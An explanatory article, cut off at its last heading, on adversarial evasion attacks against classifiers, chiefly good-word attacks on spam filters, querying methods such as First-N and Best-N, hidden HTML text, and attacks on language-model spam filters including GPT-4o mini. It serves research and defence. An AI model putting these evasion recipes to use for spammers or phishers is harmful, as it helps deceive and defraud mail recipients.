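# Adversarial attacks on classifiers, from good words in spam to projected gradient descent

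## How classifiers score inputs and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give it the wrong label. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes: email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malicious and harmless ones, photographs into cats, trucks and so on. A learning algorithm fits the classifier's rules to a training set of labelled examples. The survey *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first attacks on such programs to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. Attacks gained wide attention a decade later, when they were used against neural networks that recognise images.

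### Features, scores and labels

Software must convert an email or a photograph into a list of numbers, called features and written x = (x₁, …, x_d), before a classifier can score it. In a spam filter, a feature might be 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. In a detector of malicious PDF files, it might be how many times a certain keyword occurs in the file's code. In an image, the features are the pixels' brightness values.

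The classifier computes a single number, the score g(x), from this list and compares it with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) uses a threshold of zero, labelling inputs with scores below it "legitimate" and all others "malicious". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. With more than two classes, the classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so an attack has to make some wrong class score higher than the right one.

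The simplest score is linear. Each feature has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum plus a constant:

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Take a made-up spam filter that looks for only four words, with b = −0.5.

| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prize | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| free | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| meeting | −1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| attached | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
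| Score | | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The original message contains "prize" and "free" and scores 1.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.9, so the filter marks it as spam. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 1.1, to 0.8. Adding "attached" too lowers it to −0.1, and the message gets through with its offer intact. In a linear score, each word shifts the total by its own weight whatever else the message contains, so an attacker who knows the weights can rank the words once and reuse the ranking on every message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, show that a real naive Bayes filter, the most popular type when they wrote, also reduces to a list of word weights and a threshold.

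The altered message is a false negative, a spam message that the filter labels legitimate. The opposite error, a legitimate message labelled spam, is a false positive. The false negative rate is the share of all spam that gets through, and the false positive rate is the share of all legitimate mail that the filter blocks. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. If the operator of the four-word filter lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.2, the filter catches the altered message again, but it also blocks any legitimate mail that scores between −0.2 and 0. A false negative rate therefore means little without the matching false positive rate. Lowd and Meek held the false positive rate at 10% for both of the filters they compared.

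For images, most of the experiments use one of three public collections:

- MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 255.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck; according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers.
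- ImageNet, in the form used for the yearly contest that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) documents, has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

### Neural networks and the input gradient

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the features, as a linear classifier does, and passes it through a fixed curve. The next layer takes weighted sums of those results. Biggio and colleagues write out the case with one layer of m hidden units and an S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

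δ_k(x) = σ(v_k1 x₁ + … + v_kd x_d + b_k), for each hidden unit k

g(x) = σ(w₁δ₁(x) + … + w_mδ_m(x) + b)

This score lies between 0 and 1, so the natural threshold is 0.5. A deep network has many such layers, often with a different curve, and may have millions of weights. An attacker can no longer count on a feature having one fixed effect on the score. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, with a slope of 0.25 where the weighted sum is 0 and about 0.007 where it is 5. Brightening the same pixel by the same amount can therefore change the score a lot in one image and hardly at all in another.

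The input gradient captures this dependence. It is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly, written ∇g(x), with one entry ∂g/∂xᵢ per feature. For the linear score the input gradient is just w, the same at every input. For the one-layer network the chain rule gives

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) · Σ_k w_k δ_k(x)(1 − δ_k(x)) v_ki

The sum runs over all the routes from feature i to the output. Each term is the product of the weight into the hidden unit, the slope of that unit's curve and the weight out of it. The sum is then multiplied by the slope of the final curve. To lower the score, an attacker raises the features whose entries are negative and lowers those whose entries are positive. These entries are rates of change that hold only near x, so they become inaccurate after a large enough move. They also assume that features can change by small amounts. An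 attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only add or remove whole words in an email, so for email the gradient is only a guide to which whole-word changes to try.

Gradients were already the standard tool for training networks, and it is easy to confuse that use with this one. Write θ for all the weights of a model and loss(θ, x, y) for a number that grows as the model's output for input x departs from the right label y. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from MIT, set the two problems side by side:

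training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y), averaged over the training examples

attack: hold θ fixed and choose a change δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ must come from a permitted set of small changes. In the four-word filter, the derivative of the score with respect to a weight is the feature value, ∂g/∂wᵢ = xᵢ, and the derivative with respect to a feature is the weight, ∂g/∂xᵢ = wᵢ. Suppose the filter lets a spam message through. Training on that message raises the weights of the words in it, which moves the decision boundary for all later mail. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes which words occur in one message, to move it across the existing boundary.

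As Grosse and Ba point out in *Optimizing the Input*, a lecture at the University of Toronto, the computation graph used to calculate the training gradient also gives the gradient with respect to the input, so no special method is needed.

### The size of a change

An attacker who can change anything can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and then the label "truck" is correct. Experiments therefore limit the change. For images, the limit is usually set with a norm, a single number that measures the size of all the changes together. Three norms matter here. Suppose the attacker changes three pixel values by +3, −4 and 0.

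- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature: 4.

The choice of norm matters more as the number of features grows. Adding 1 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit is a change of size 784 in ℓ1, 28 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. Adding 28 to a single pixel is a change of size 28 in all three. Both changes have the same ℓ2 norm, but the first brightens the whole image too slightly to see, while the second makes a dot. According to Biggio and Roli, limiting an attack on an image in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ usually leads to slight changes across all the pixels, like a blur, while limiting it in ℓ1 usually leads to large changes in a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise. For features that are only 0 or 1, such as the words in the toy filter, the ℓ1 norm counts the words that the attacker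 adds or removes.

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. It is written ε in most work on images and d_max in the papers by Biggio and colleagues. A budget can be interpreted only if its norm and scale are known. Many papers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and on that scale an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to about 25 of the original grey levels.

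Norms only roughly measure what a person would notice. Shifting a handwritten 7 sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values a lot, but a person still sees the same 7. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits are highly restrictive and match real threats imperfectly. They argue that the limits are still precise enough to work with, and that a model which fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right for images, where the attacker can usually change the pixels freely. It is less obvious for malware, where a detector might be weak only against changes that would stop the malicious file from working.

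### The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, nobody can properly test a claim that a classifier is robust, because either no experiment could refute the claim or an attacker with unlimited powers could refute it trivially.

The goal differs from case to case. A spammer or a malware author wants one particular error, the false negative. An attacker of an image classifier may be content with any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or may insist on a chosen one (a targeted attack). There is also the matter of how far past the boundary to go. Some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. Others fix the budget and push the score as far as it will go:

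minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where x⁰ is the original malicious input and d measures the distance from it. Biggio and colleagues chose this form for a practical reason. An input that only just crosses the boundary, like the message that scored −0.1, fails as soon as the defender adjusts the threshold a little. The two forms also produce different measurements, since the first gives a typical distance to the nearest error and the second gives an error rate at a stated budget. Results of one type don't convert directly into the other.

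NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In Biggio and colleagues' gray-box case, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not the trained weights or the training data. The attacker then collects similar data, labels it with the target's answers if they are available, trains a surrogate classifier on it and attacks the surrogate, hoping that the result also works on the target. Biggio and Roli doubt that a literal zero-knowledge attack exists. For example, anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it takes in pixels and was trained on pictures of animals.

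Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle to justify giving the attacker full knowledge. This old rule of cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, because designs leak. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same limits, but the reverse does not hold.

The changes an attacker can make depend on the type of input. Spam must stay readable and still make its offer. A malicious PDF must still do its damage. Because removing content could break the file, Biggio and colleagues treat removal as infeasible, so feature counts may rise but not fall. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255.

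All of this concerns an attacker who acts after training is over. NIST calls that an evasion attack and separates it from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training, for instance by planting examples or switching labels. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and they remarked that some users might mislabel mail maliciously. A spammer who volunteered in order to do that would be poisoning the filter, whereas adding "meeting" to a message is evasion. The attacks from good words to projected gradient descent are all evasion attacks, which leave the trained classifier unchanged.

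### Why test accuracy does not cover an opponent

A classifier is usually measured by its accuracy on a test set, which contains examples from the same source as the training data that weren't used in training. If it labels 99% of them correctly, one can expect it to be right about 99% of the time on further examples drawn at random from that source. An attacker, however, picks inputs because the classifier gets them wrong, so all of the traffic can consist of inputs from the 1% it mislabels, or of misclassified inputs that the source would practically never produce. Mądry and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the training objective rather than the learning algorithm. They see no reason to expect ordinary training to produce robustness, because it minimises the average loss over the data and doesn't account for an adversary.

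More testing of the same type does not help much. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have a chance of just under 0.1% of turning up even one failure, so by that test the system looks the same as one that never fails. Somebody who searches for the failure may find it quickly. The quantity that matters against an opponent is the loss at the worst permitted change to each input,

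average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted x′ of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

and the max inside the brackets is what makes it hard to measure. A few thousand samples give a good estimate of an average. A maximum over all permitted changes to an image with thousands of pixels is usually out of reach, and researchers put the best attack they have in its place.

Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the attacker's budget. They sketch two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate at a budget of zero but loses accuracy faster as the budget grows. Anyone choosing by ordinary test accuracy would pick this more fragile classifier. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Measured robust accuracy can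 overstate how robust a classifier is, because a failed attack may have been too weak to find an existing error.

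## Adding legitimate words to spam, 2004–2005

By 2004, many spam filters used labelled mail to learn which words indicate spam, and spammers had begun padding their messages with words from ordinary correspondence. People disagreed about whether the padding worked, which depends on how the filter combines its evidence.

### How naive Bayes turns word counts into weights

A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses Bayes' rule to convert those frequencies into odds that a new message is spam. The "naive" part is an assumption that words occur independently of one another within each class, which lets the filter simply multiply their probabilities. With Xᵢ recording whether word i occurs in the message,

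P(spam | X) / P(legit | X) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × ∏ᵢ [P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)]

This is a linear score, with one weight per word. The weight is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. Absent words also contribute terms, but these are close to zero for words that occur in a small share of messages, so the made-up example here omits them.

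| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mortgage | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | +3.00 |
| rates | 6% | 1% | 6 | +1.79 |
| thanks | 2% | 10% | 1/5 | −1.61 |
| Tuesday | 1% | 8% | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| quorum | 0.02% | 0.005% | 4 | +1.39 |

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the prior term is zero, and that the filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed 9 to 1, a log-odds score of 2.20. A message containing "mortgage" and "rates" scores 4.79, or odds of 120 to 1, so the filter blocks it. Adding "Tuesday" divides the odds by eight, to 15 to 1. Adding "thanks" as well divides them by five, to 3 to 1, and the filter lets the message through. Adding "quorum" to the original message instead would raise the odds to 480 to 1. Although the word is unrelated to mortgages, most messages containing it in this example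 are spam padded with dictionary words.

Logistic regression, the other filter in the main study of these attacks, also has one weight per word and a threshold. Naive Bayes computes each weight from that word's own two frequencies, but logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to make the training labels as probable as possible. If "mortgage" and "rates" nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, while logistic regression splits it between their weights.

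### The first tests

In December 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filters, predicted that padding spam with legitimate words would fail. A spammer would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's own mail, such as friends' names or terms from work, and these differ for every recipient. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence, along with Graham's prediction and the opinions of software vendors. The vendors' opinions matched their products: companies that sold non-Bayesian filters said padding worked, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

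In 2004, Graham-Cumming ran two tests against POPFile, a Bayesian filter. In the passive test, he added random words to a short spam message without using any feedback from the filter. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the active test, each message also carried a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. He used the results to train a second Bayesian filter to identify the words that helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that got spam through. He thought the active attack was impractical, and turning off remote images stops it.

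Wittel and Wu tested an easy improvement the same year in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took one very short spam message, an advertisement for a spyware remover, and added between 10 and 400 random words, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words they tried. They drew the words from a dictionary in one series and from a list of common English words in the other. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on mail from a pool of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. CRM114 caught every version in both series. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse.

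| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

SpamBayes labelled none of the versions with 50 added common words legitimate, so later papers' claim that 50 words are enough to get past it is right only if "unsure" counts as getting past. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped a little, reducing the number of 100-word versions that passed from 943 to 735.

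The success of plain dictionary words against SpamBayes contradicts the POPFile result. Wittel and Wu suggested that differences in training mail or scoring could explain this. Their test messages may also be responsible. Graham-Cumming passed on a criticism that the messages had almost no header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. Without headers, a filter has little evidence for the added words to outweigh. The experiment also used only one spam message.

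### A filter trained on Hotmail

In 2005, Lowd and Meek worked at a larger scale, training a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter, which they call maximum entropy, on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages from before May 2004. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first eight days of that month. The features were all words and other tokens in the subject and body, plus many from the headers, provided they occurred at least ten times. This left just under 290,000 features. With both filters at a false positive rate of 10%, logistic regression let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

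To compare the two sets of weights, they rescaled each so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding good words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in logistic regression, so an attacker needs at least eight words against naive Bayes but could in principle need only two against logistic regression.

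Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam on average, because the words' average weight was positive in both filters. About 132 of them would double the median blocked message's distance from the naive Bayes threshold, and about 555 would do the same for logistic regression. Lowd and Meek give the same reason as Graham-Cumming, that most email was by then spam and much of the spam already contained random words. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, add that people seldom use most dictionary words in real correspondence, so such words score neutral at best.

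Common English words did better, but an attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word counts. Many of these words are also common in spam. The frequency-ratio attack corrects for this by dividing each word's frequency in a public body of English text by its frequency in a public spam archive, then using the words with the highest ratios. Naive Bayes sets its weights in nearly the same way, but the attacker uses news articles or forum posts in place of private mail they can't read.

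| Source of legitimate English | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters news, 1987 | 112 | 735 |
| Written British English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet posts, 1992 | 257 | 149 |

The headline figures for this attack, 112 and 149 words, come from different word sources. The best source against one filter was the worst against the other, and an attacker without feedback cannot tell which to use. An attacker who chose Usenet or spoken English would need up to about 260 words. All these counts were calculated from the filters' weights and extrapolated to the median message.

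Lowd and Meek refute Paul Graham only in part, because his argument concerned filters trained on one person's mail. They had too few labelled messages per person to train personal filters, so they trained each filter for all users, and a word that was good for one Hotmail user was then good for all of them. On the other hand, the 10% false positive rate probably makes the filters look harder to fool than working ones. Some of those false positives were labelling errors, but a provider would still want to block less legitimate mail, and both filters were more vulnerable in a brief trial at 5%.

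### Finding good words by querying the filter

An attacker with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which arrive. Lowd and Meek describe two ways to build a word list from the results. Both start with a subroutine called FindWitness, which takes one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker edits the passed message one word at a time, first deleting words that the blocked message lacks and then adding words that it contains, and sends each version through the filter until one is blocked. That version differs by one word from the version before it, so the earlier one is barely legitimate and the later one is barely spam.

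First-N then tests dictionary words by adding each one alone to the barely-spam message. If the filter passes the result, the added word is a good word, and the attacker stops after finding n of them. Suppose the barely-spam message is 0.1 above the threshold in the made-up filter. "Thanks" (−1.61) and "Tuesday" (−2.08) would each bring it below the threshold, and the attacker could not tell from the filter's answers that "Tuesday" is the better of the two. The procedure can fail if the two witness messages differ by a word with a very large weight, because then few good words are strong enough to change the verdict. The attacker then has to start again from another pair.

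Best-N looks for the heaviest good words, by using spammy words as counterweights:

1. Collect good words as First-N does, but from the whole dictionary.
2. Add each dictionary word to the barely-legitimate message, and note as bad words those that get it blocked.
3. Put one bad word into the barely-spam message, together with each good word in turn. If the filter passes the result, the good word outweighs the bad one.
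4. If the good words that outweigh it, together with any already kept, number fewer than n, keep them all and continue among the lighter ones. Otherwise discard the lighter ones.
5. Repeat with other bad words until the list is full. If ten in a row change nothing, fill the list at random from the words still in play.

Adding "rates" (+1.79) to the barely-spam message raises its score to 1.89 above the threshold. Adding "Tuesday" as well lowers the score to 0.19 below the threshold, while adding "thanks" instead leaves it 0.28 above. The filter labels the first version legitimate and the second spam, so the attacker learns that "Tuesday" is the stronger word without seeing any scores.

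Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times on each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. These are the numbers of words needed to pass half of the blocked spam, with the queries spent on finding them:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Logistic regression: words (queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency ratio, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

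Logistic regression made fewer errors than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but an attacker who could query the filter needed only about a third as many added words to defeat it. Even the crude First-N list defeated logistic regression with fewer words than the Best-N list, which took more queries to build, needed against naive Bayes. Logistic regression's extra accuracy came with a few very large weights, which an attacker can find by querying. A passive attacker has to guess and seldom picks the words with those weights, so logistic regression was slightly more robust than naive Bayes to passive attacks on the same mail.

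Whether 60,000 queries are practical depends on the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million past a filter, but think 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. More than 60% of the time, First-N found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries, far fewer than its average.

### Smaller weights and retraining

If large weights make the filter vulnerable, shrinking them should help. Logistic regression can do this with a prior that pulls the weights towards zero during training, and the pull is stronger when the prior's variance is smaller. Lowd and Meek cut the variance from 0.1 to 0.01. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, which would raise the Best-N attack from nine words to between 14 and 18, still well below the 29 needed against naive Bayes. The number of queries also rose, but at most tripled. An even smaller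 variance might have helped more, while making the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

They doubted that looking for lists of unrelated words would help much, since a spammer can find or generate plausible paragraphs containing the same words. Adding random errors to the filter's answers would not help much either, because the attacker can repeat each query and average the results. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had proposed computing the spammer's best move and adjusting the filter in advance, but their method assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the original filter and was unaware of the adjustment.

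Retraining the filters on padded spam countered the attack. Lowd and Meek split their test mail into two halves of 5,000 messages. They padded the spam in each half with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 good words, adding one at a time until the message got through or they had added 100. With this padding, the original naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam when the words came from a First-N list and 87% less when they came from a Best-N list. The original logistic regression filter blocked over 99% less with either list. They then added one padded half to the training data, duplicated to give it more weight, and tested on the other half. The amount of padded spam each retrained filter blocked was within 1.4% of the amount of unpadded spam the original had blocked.

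The result is less reassuring than the figures suggest, because the spammer keeps using the same 1,000 words after the filter has learned them and never queries the retrained filter for new ones. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. Retraining also affects legitimate mail, because a filter that learns that spammers write "thanks" will count the word as evidence of spam in everyone's mail. Graham-Cumming cites two tests by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which common words in the training spam lowered the share of blocked messages that were spam, from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. A spammer who adds common words for that purpose is poisoning the filter's training.

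### Scoring a message in parts

Padding spam with good words works because a linear filter adds up the scores of all the words, so enough good words can outweigh any number of spam words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) tried to remove this weakness in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*. Their filter divides each message into parts, scores each part with logistic regression, and calls the message spam if any part is spam. The good words then can't cancel the sales pitch, as long as they are in a different part.

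They compared four ways of dividing a message. Split-half cuts it in the middle. Split-term sorts its words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups, by their frequencies in the training mail. Split-projection and split-subtraction compare the whole message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one, and derive one part from each comparison. They divided 36,674 messages, in date order, into eleven blocks. They trained each filter on one block and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test block. The filters used only 500 features, and about 90% of the added words were not among them, which is likely when a spammer doesn't know the feature list. They set the threshold so that 90% of the messages labelled spam were actually spam.

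| Filter | Share of spam caught, no words added | Share caught, 500 words added to half the spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Logistic regression, undivided | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Support vector machine, undivided | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes, undivided | 98.4% | 50.0% |

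Only half of the spam carried extra words, so a catch rate near 50% is roughly what we would expect if every padded message got through. Only split-term still performed well. Dropping the neutral and legitimate words made a filter immune to padding, but it never caught more than 76% of spam, so the good words carry information that a filter needs.

Jorgensen and colleagues also attacked their own defence. Against split-half, they placed three good words before and after every six words of the message so that both halves contained enough good words, and the catch rate fell to 50.6%. In a harsher test, they gave the attacker the exact training mail and feature list, and added every known good word to every spam message. Undivided logistic regression then caught 6% of the spam, while split-term caught 74% but with many more false alarms. They considered all the filters defeated for practical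 purposes. Retraining on padded spam made nearly all of them effective again in that test, but only because the training and test messages contained the same words.

Karlberger and colleagues replaced spammy words with less spammy synonyms from a thesaurus instead of adding words. They tested this on 100 spam messages from May 2007, sometimes also swapping letters for similar-looking characters. The number that passed rose from 25 to 56 against the filter DSPAM, but only from 25 to 32 against SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 against Gmail. The changes fooled SpamAssassin's Bayesian component quite often, cutting the share of messages that received its highest spam score from 30% to 2%. SpamAssassin still blocked most of the messages because it also checks links against a list of known spam sites, and a single bad link could add enough to the score to exceed the spam threshold on its own.

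### Hidden text and filters built on language models

Recipients would normally see the padding, but spammers can hide it by writing the email in HTML, the language of web pages. They can set the text to size zero, make it transparent or give it the colour of the background, and a filter that reads the source code will still process it. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, calls this hidden text salting and reported in January 2025 that it had become more common in the second half of 2024. One phishing email, which posed as the retailer Harbor Freight, was in English but contained hidden French sentences. Microsoft's filtering service recorded its language as French.

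Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, gives more examples. A fake PayPal message concealed the sentence "Great news, we've got your order", and a fake health insurance message concealed a line about soup recipes. Both use good words in the 2005 sense. Some of the other salt is random characters, placed between the letters of a suspicious name such as "Wells Fargo" so that the filter can't recognise it. Talos found concealed content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, though marketing emails also hide tracking images and alternative layouts. A filter can therefore treat concealment as a warning sign, or strip out invisible text before scoring. Talos gives no success rates, so how often the salted messages got through is unknown.

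The same report describes a demonstration in which Talos asked GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to judge the intent of a phishing email from its source code. Adding a little hidden text changed the answer from "neutral" to "positive", and in a similar test it changed the answer from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". Talos tried only two prompts on one email, so the results show only that hidden text can change the model's answer.

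Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, measured the effect over whole test sets. They trained two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters on two public email collections. To find good words, they attacked a separate support vector machine with a gradient method and kept the words that the attack had raised most and that occurred only in legitimate mail. This gave 11 words for one collection and 23 for the other. Adding the words at the very start of each spam message made both models miss 100% of the spam. Adding them after the first sentence made the models miss between 27% and 53%, including versions where the words were worked into sentences. Adding them at the end usually raised the miss rate by only a few percentage points.

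Tang and Li attribute this to the way language models use earlier text as context for later text. A simpler explanation, which likely accounts for much of it, is that they cut every message to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Twenty-three unusual words at the start would fill most or all of that space and push the spam out, while words at the end of a longer message would never reach the model. For the collection of emails from the energy company Enron, the chosen words include "kaminski" and "enrononline", the kind of names and work terms that Paul Graham thought a spammer couldn't know. Tang and Li could find them because they had the company's mail.

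In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six other neural filters by changing characters, words, sentences and whole paragraphs. They note that earlier research had mostly focused on good words. One exception in their review is DeepWordBug, an algorithm that changes only a few characters and reduced a classifier's accuracy on Enron mail from 99% to 40%.

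### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Hiding soup recipes in spam is much simpler than the mathematical methods in most research on adversarial attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that this is typical, and that security practitioners have given defences against adversarial attacks low priority because the attackers they meet use simple tricks. They found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients in a public database of AI incidents. They then obtained data on about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, but among a small set of the others they found tricks that had been known for decades. According to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), two researchers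 examined 100 such pages and attributed 25 to a changed style of company name, 20 to cropping and 11 to a stretched logo, though they acknowledged that nobody can verify the attackers' intentions.

Two further cases support the argument. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the early ones are designed to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Its verdicts are also delayed, so a First-N attacker would get slow and unclear answers. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past an unknown detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams used 320 and 608 queries, and relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

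However, the phishing sample could miss gradient attacks because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. An attacker with a good gradient method would aim well past the decision boundary, so the detector would confidently label the page harmless and it would never enter the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can neither see the model nor easily query it, but it cites the same group for the lack of real cases.

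An attacker can also search for effective changes without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would search in much the same way as one with gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. First-N did something similar in 2005. The weights of a linear filter are its input gradient, so a spammer who tests words one at a time and keeps those that get a message delivered is finding the gradient's negative entries by trial and error.

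## Computing the cheapest way past a linear filter, 2004–2012

A spammer with a list of good words can get past a filter without knowing whether a cheaper change would have worked just as well. From 2004 researchers treated the search for the cheapest change as an optimisation problem:

minimise a(x) subject to g(x) < 0

As before, g(x) is the filter's score. The new quantity a(x) is what it costs the spammer to send x instead of the original message x⁰. The cost need not be money. Removing the product's name from an advertisement costs more than adding an irrelevant word, because fewer readers will buy. In the simplest version every feature has a fixed price per unit of change, and the prices add up to a weighted ℓ1 norm:

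a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁⁰| + … + a_d|x_d − x_d⁰|

### A small case by hand

Take the four-word filter again, which gives a score of 1.9 to a message containing "prize" and "free". Suppose the spammer can make four changes, at these made-up costs:

| Change | Fall in score | Cost | Fall per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add "meeting" | 1.1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Add "attached" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Replace "free" | 0.9 | 3 | 0.30 |
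| Remove "prize" | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 |

If features could change by any amount, the spammer would use only the first row, because every other row lowers the score less per unit of cost. Just over 1.73 units of "meeting" would bring the score below zero at a cost of about 1.73. But the spammer can only add whole words. Adding "meeting" leaves the score at 0.8, so the spammer also adds the next-best word, "attached", and gets past the filter at a total cost of 2.

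Working down the list always finds the cheapest set of changes when every change costs the same, but it can miss it when costs differ. Suppose that replacing "free" cost 1, adding "attached" 2 and adding "meeting" 3. The first two changes lower the score most per unit of cost, but together they lower it by only 1.8, which is not enough. Adding "meeting" as well brings the total cost to 6, whereas replacing "free" and adding "meeting" would have been enough at a cost of 4. Finding the cheapest set is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing which items of different sizes and values to pack, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

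### A game between filter and spammer

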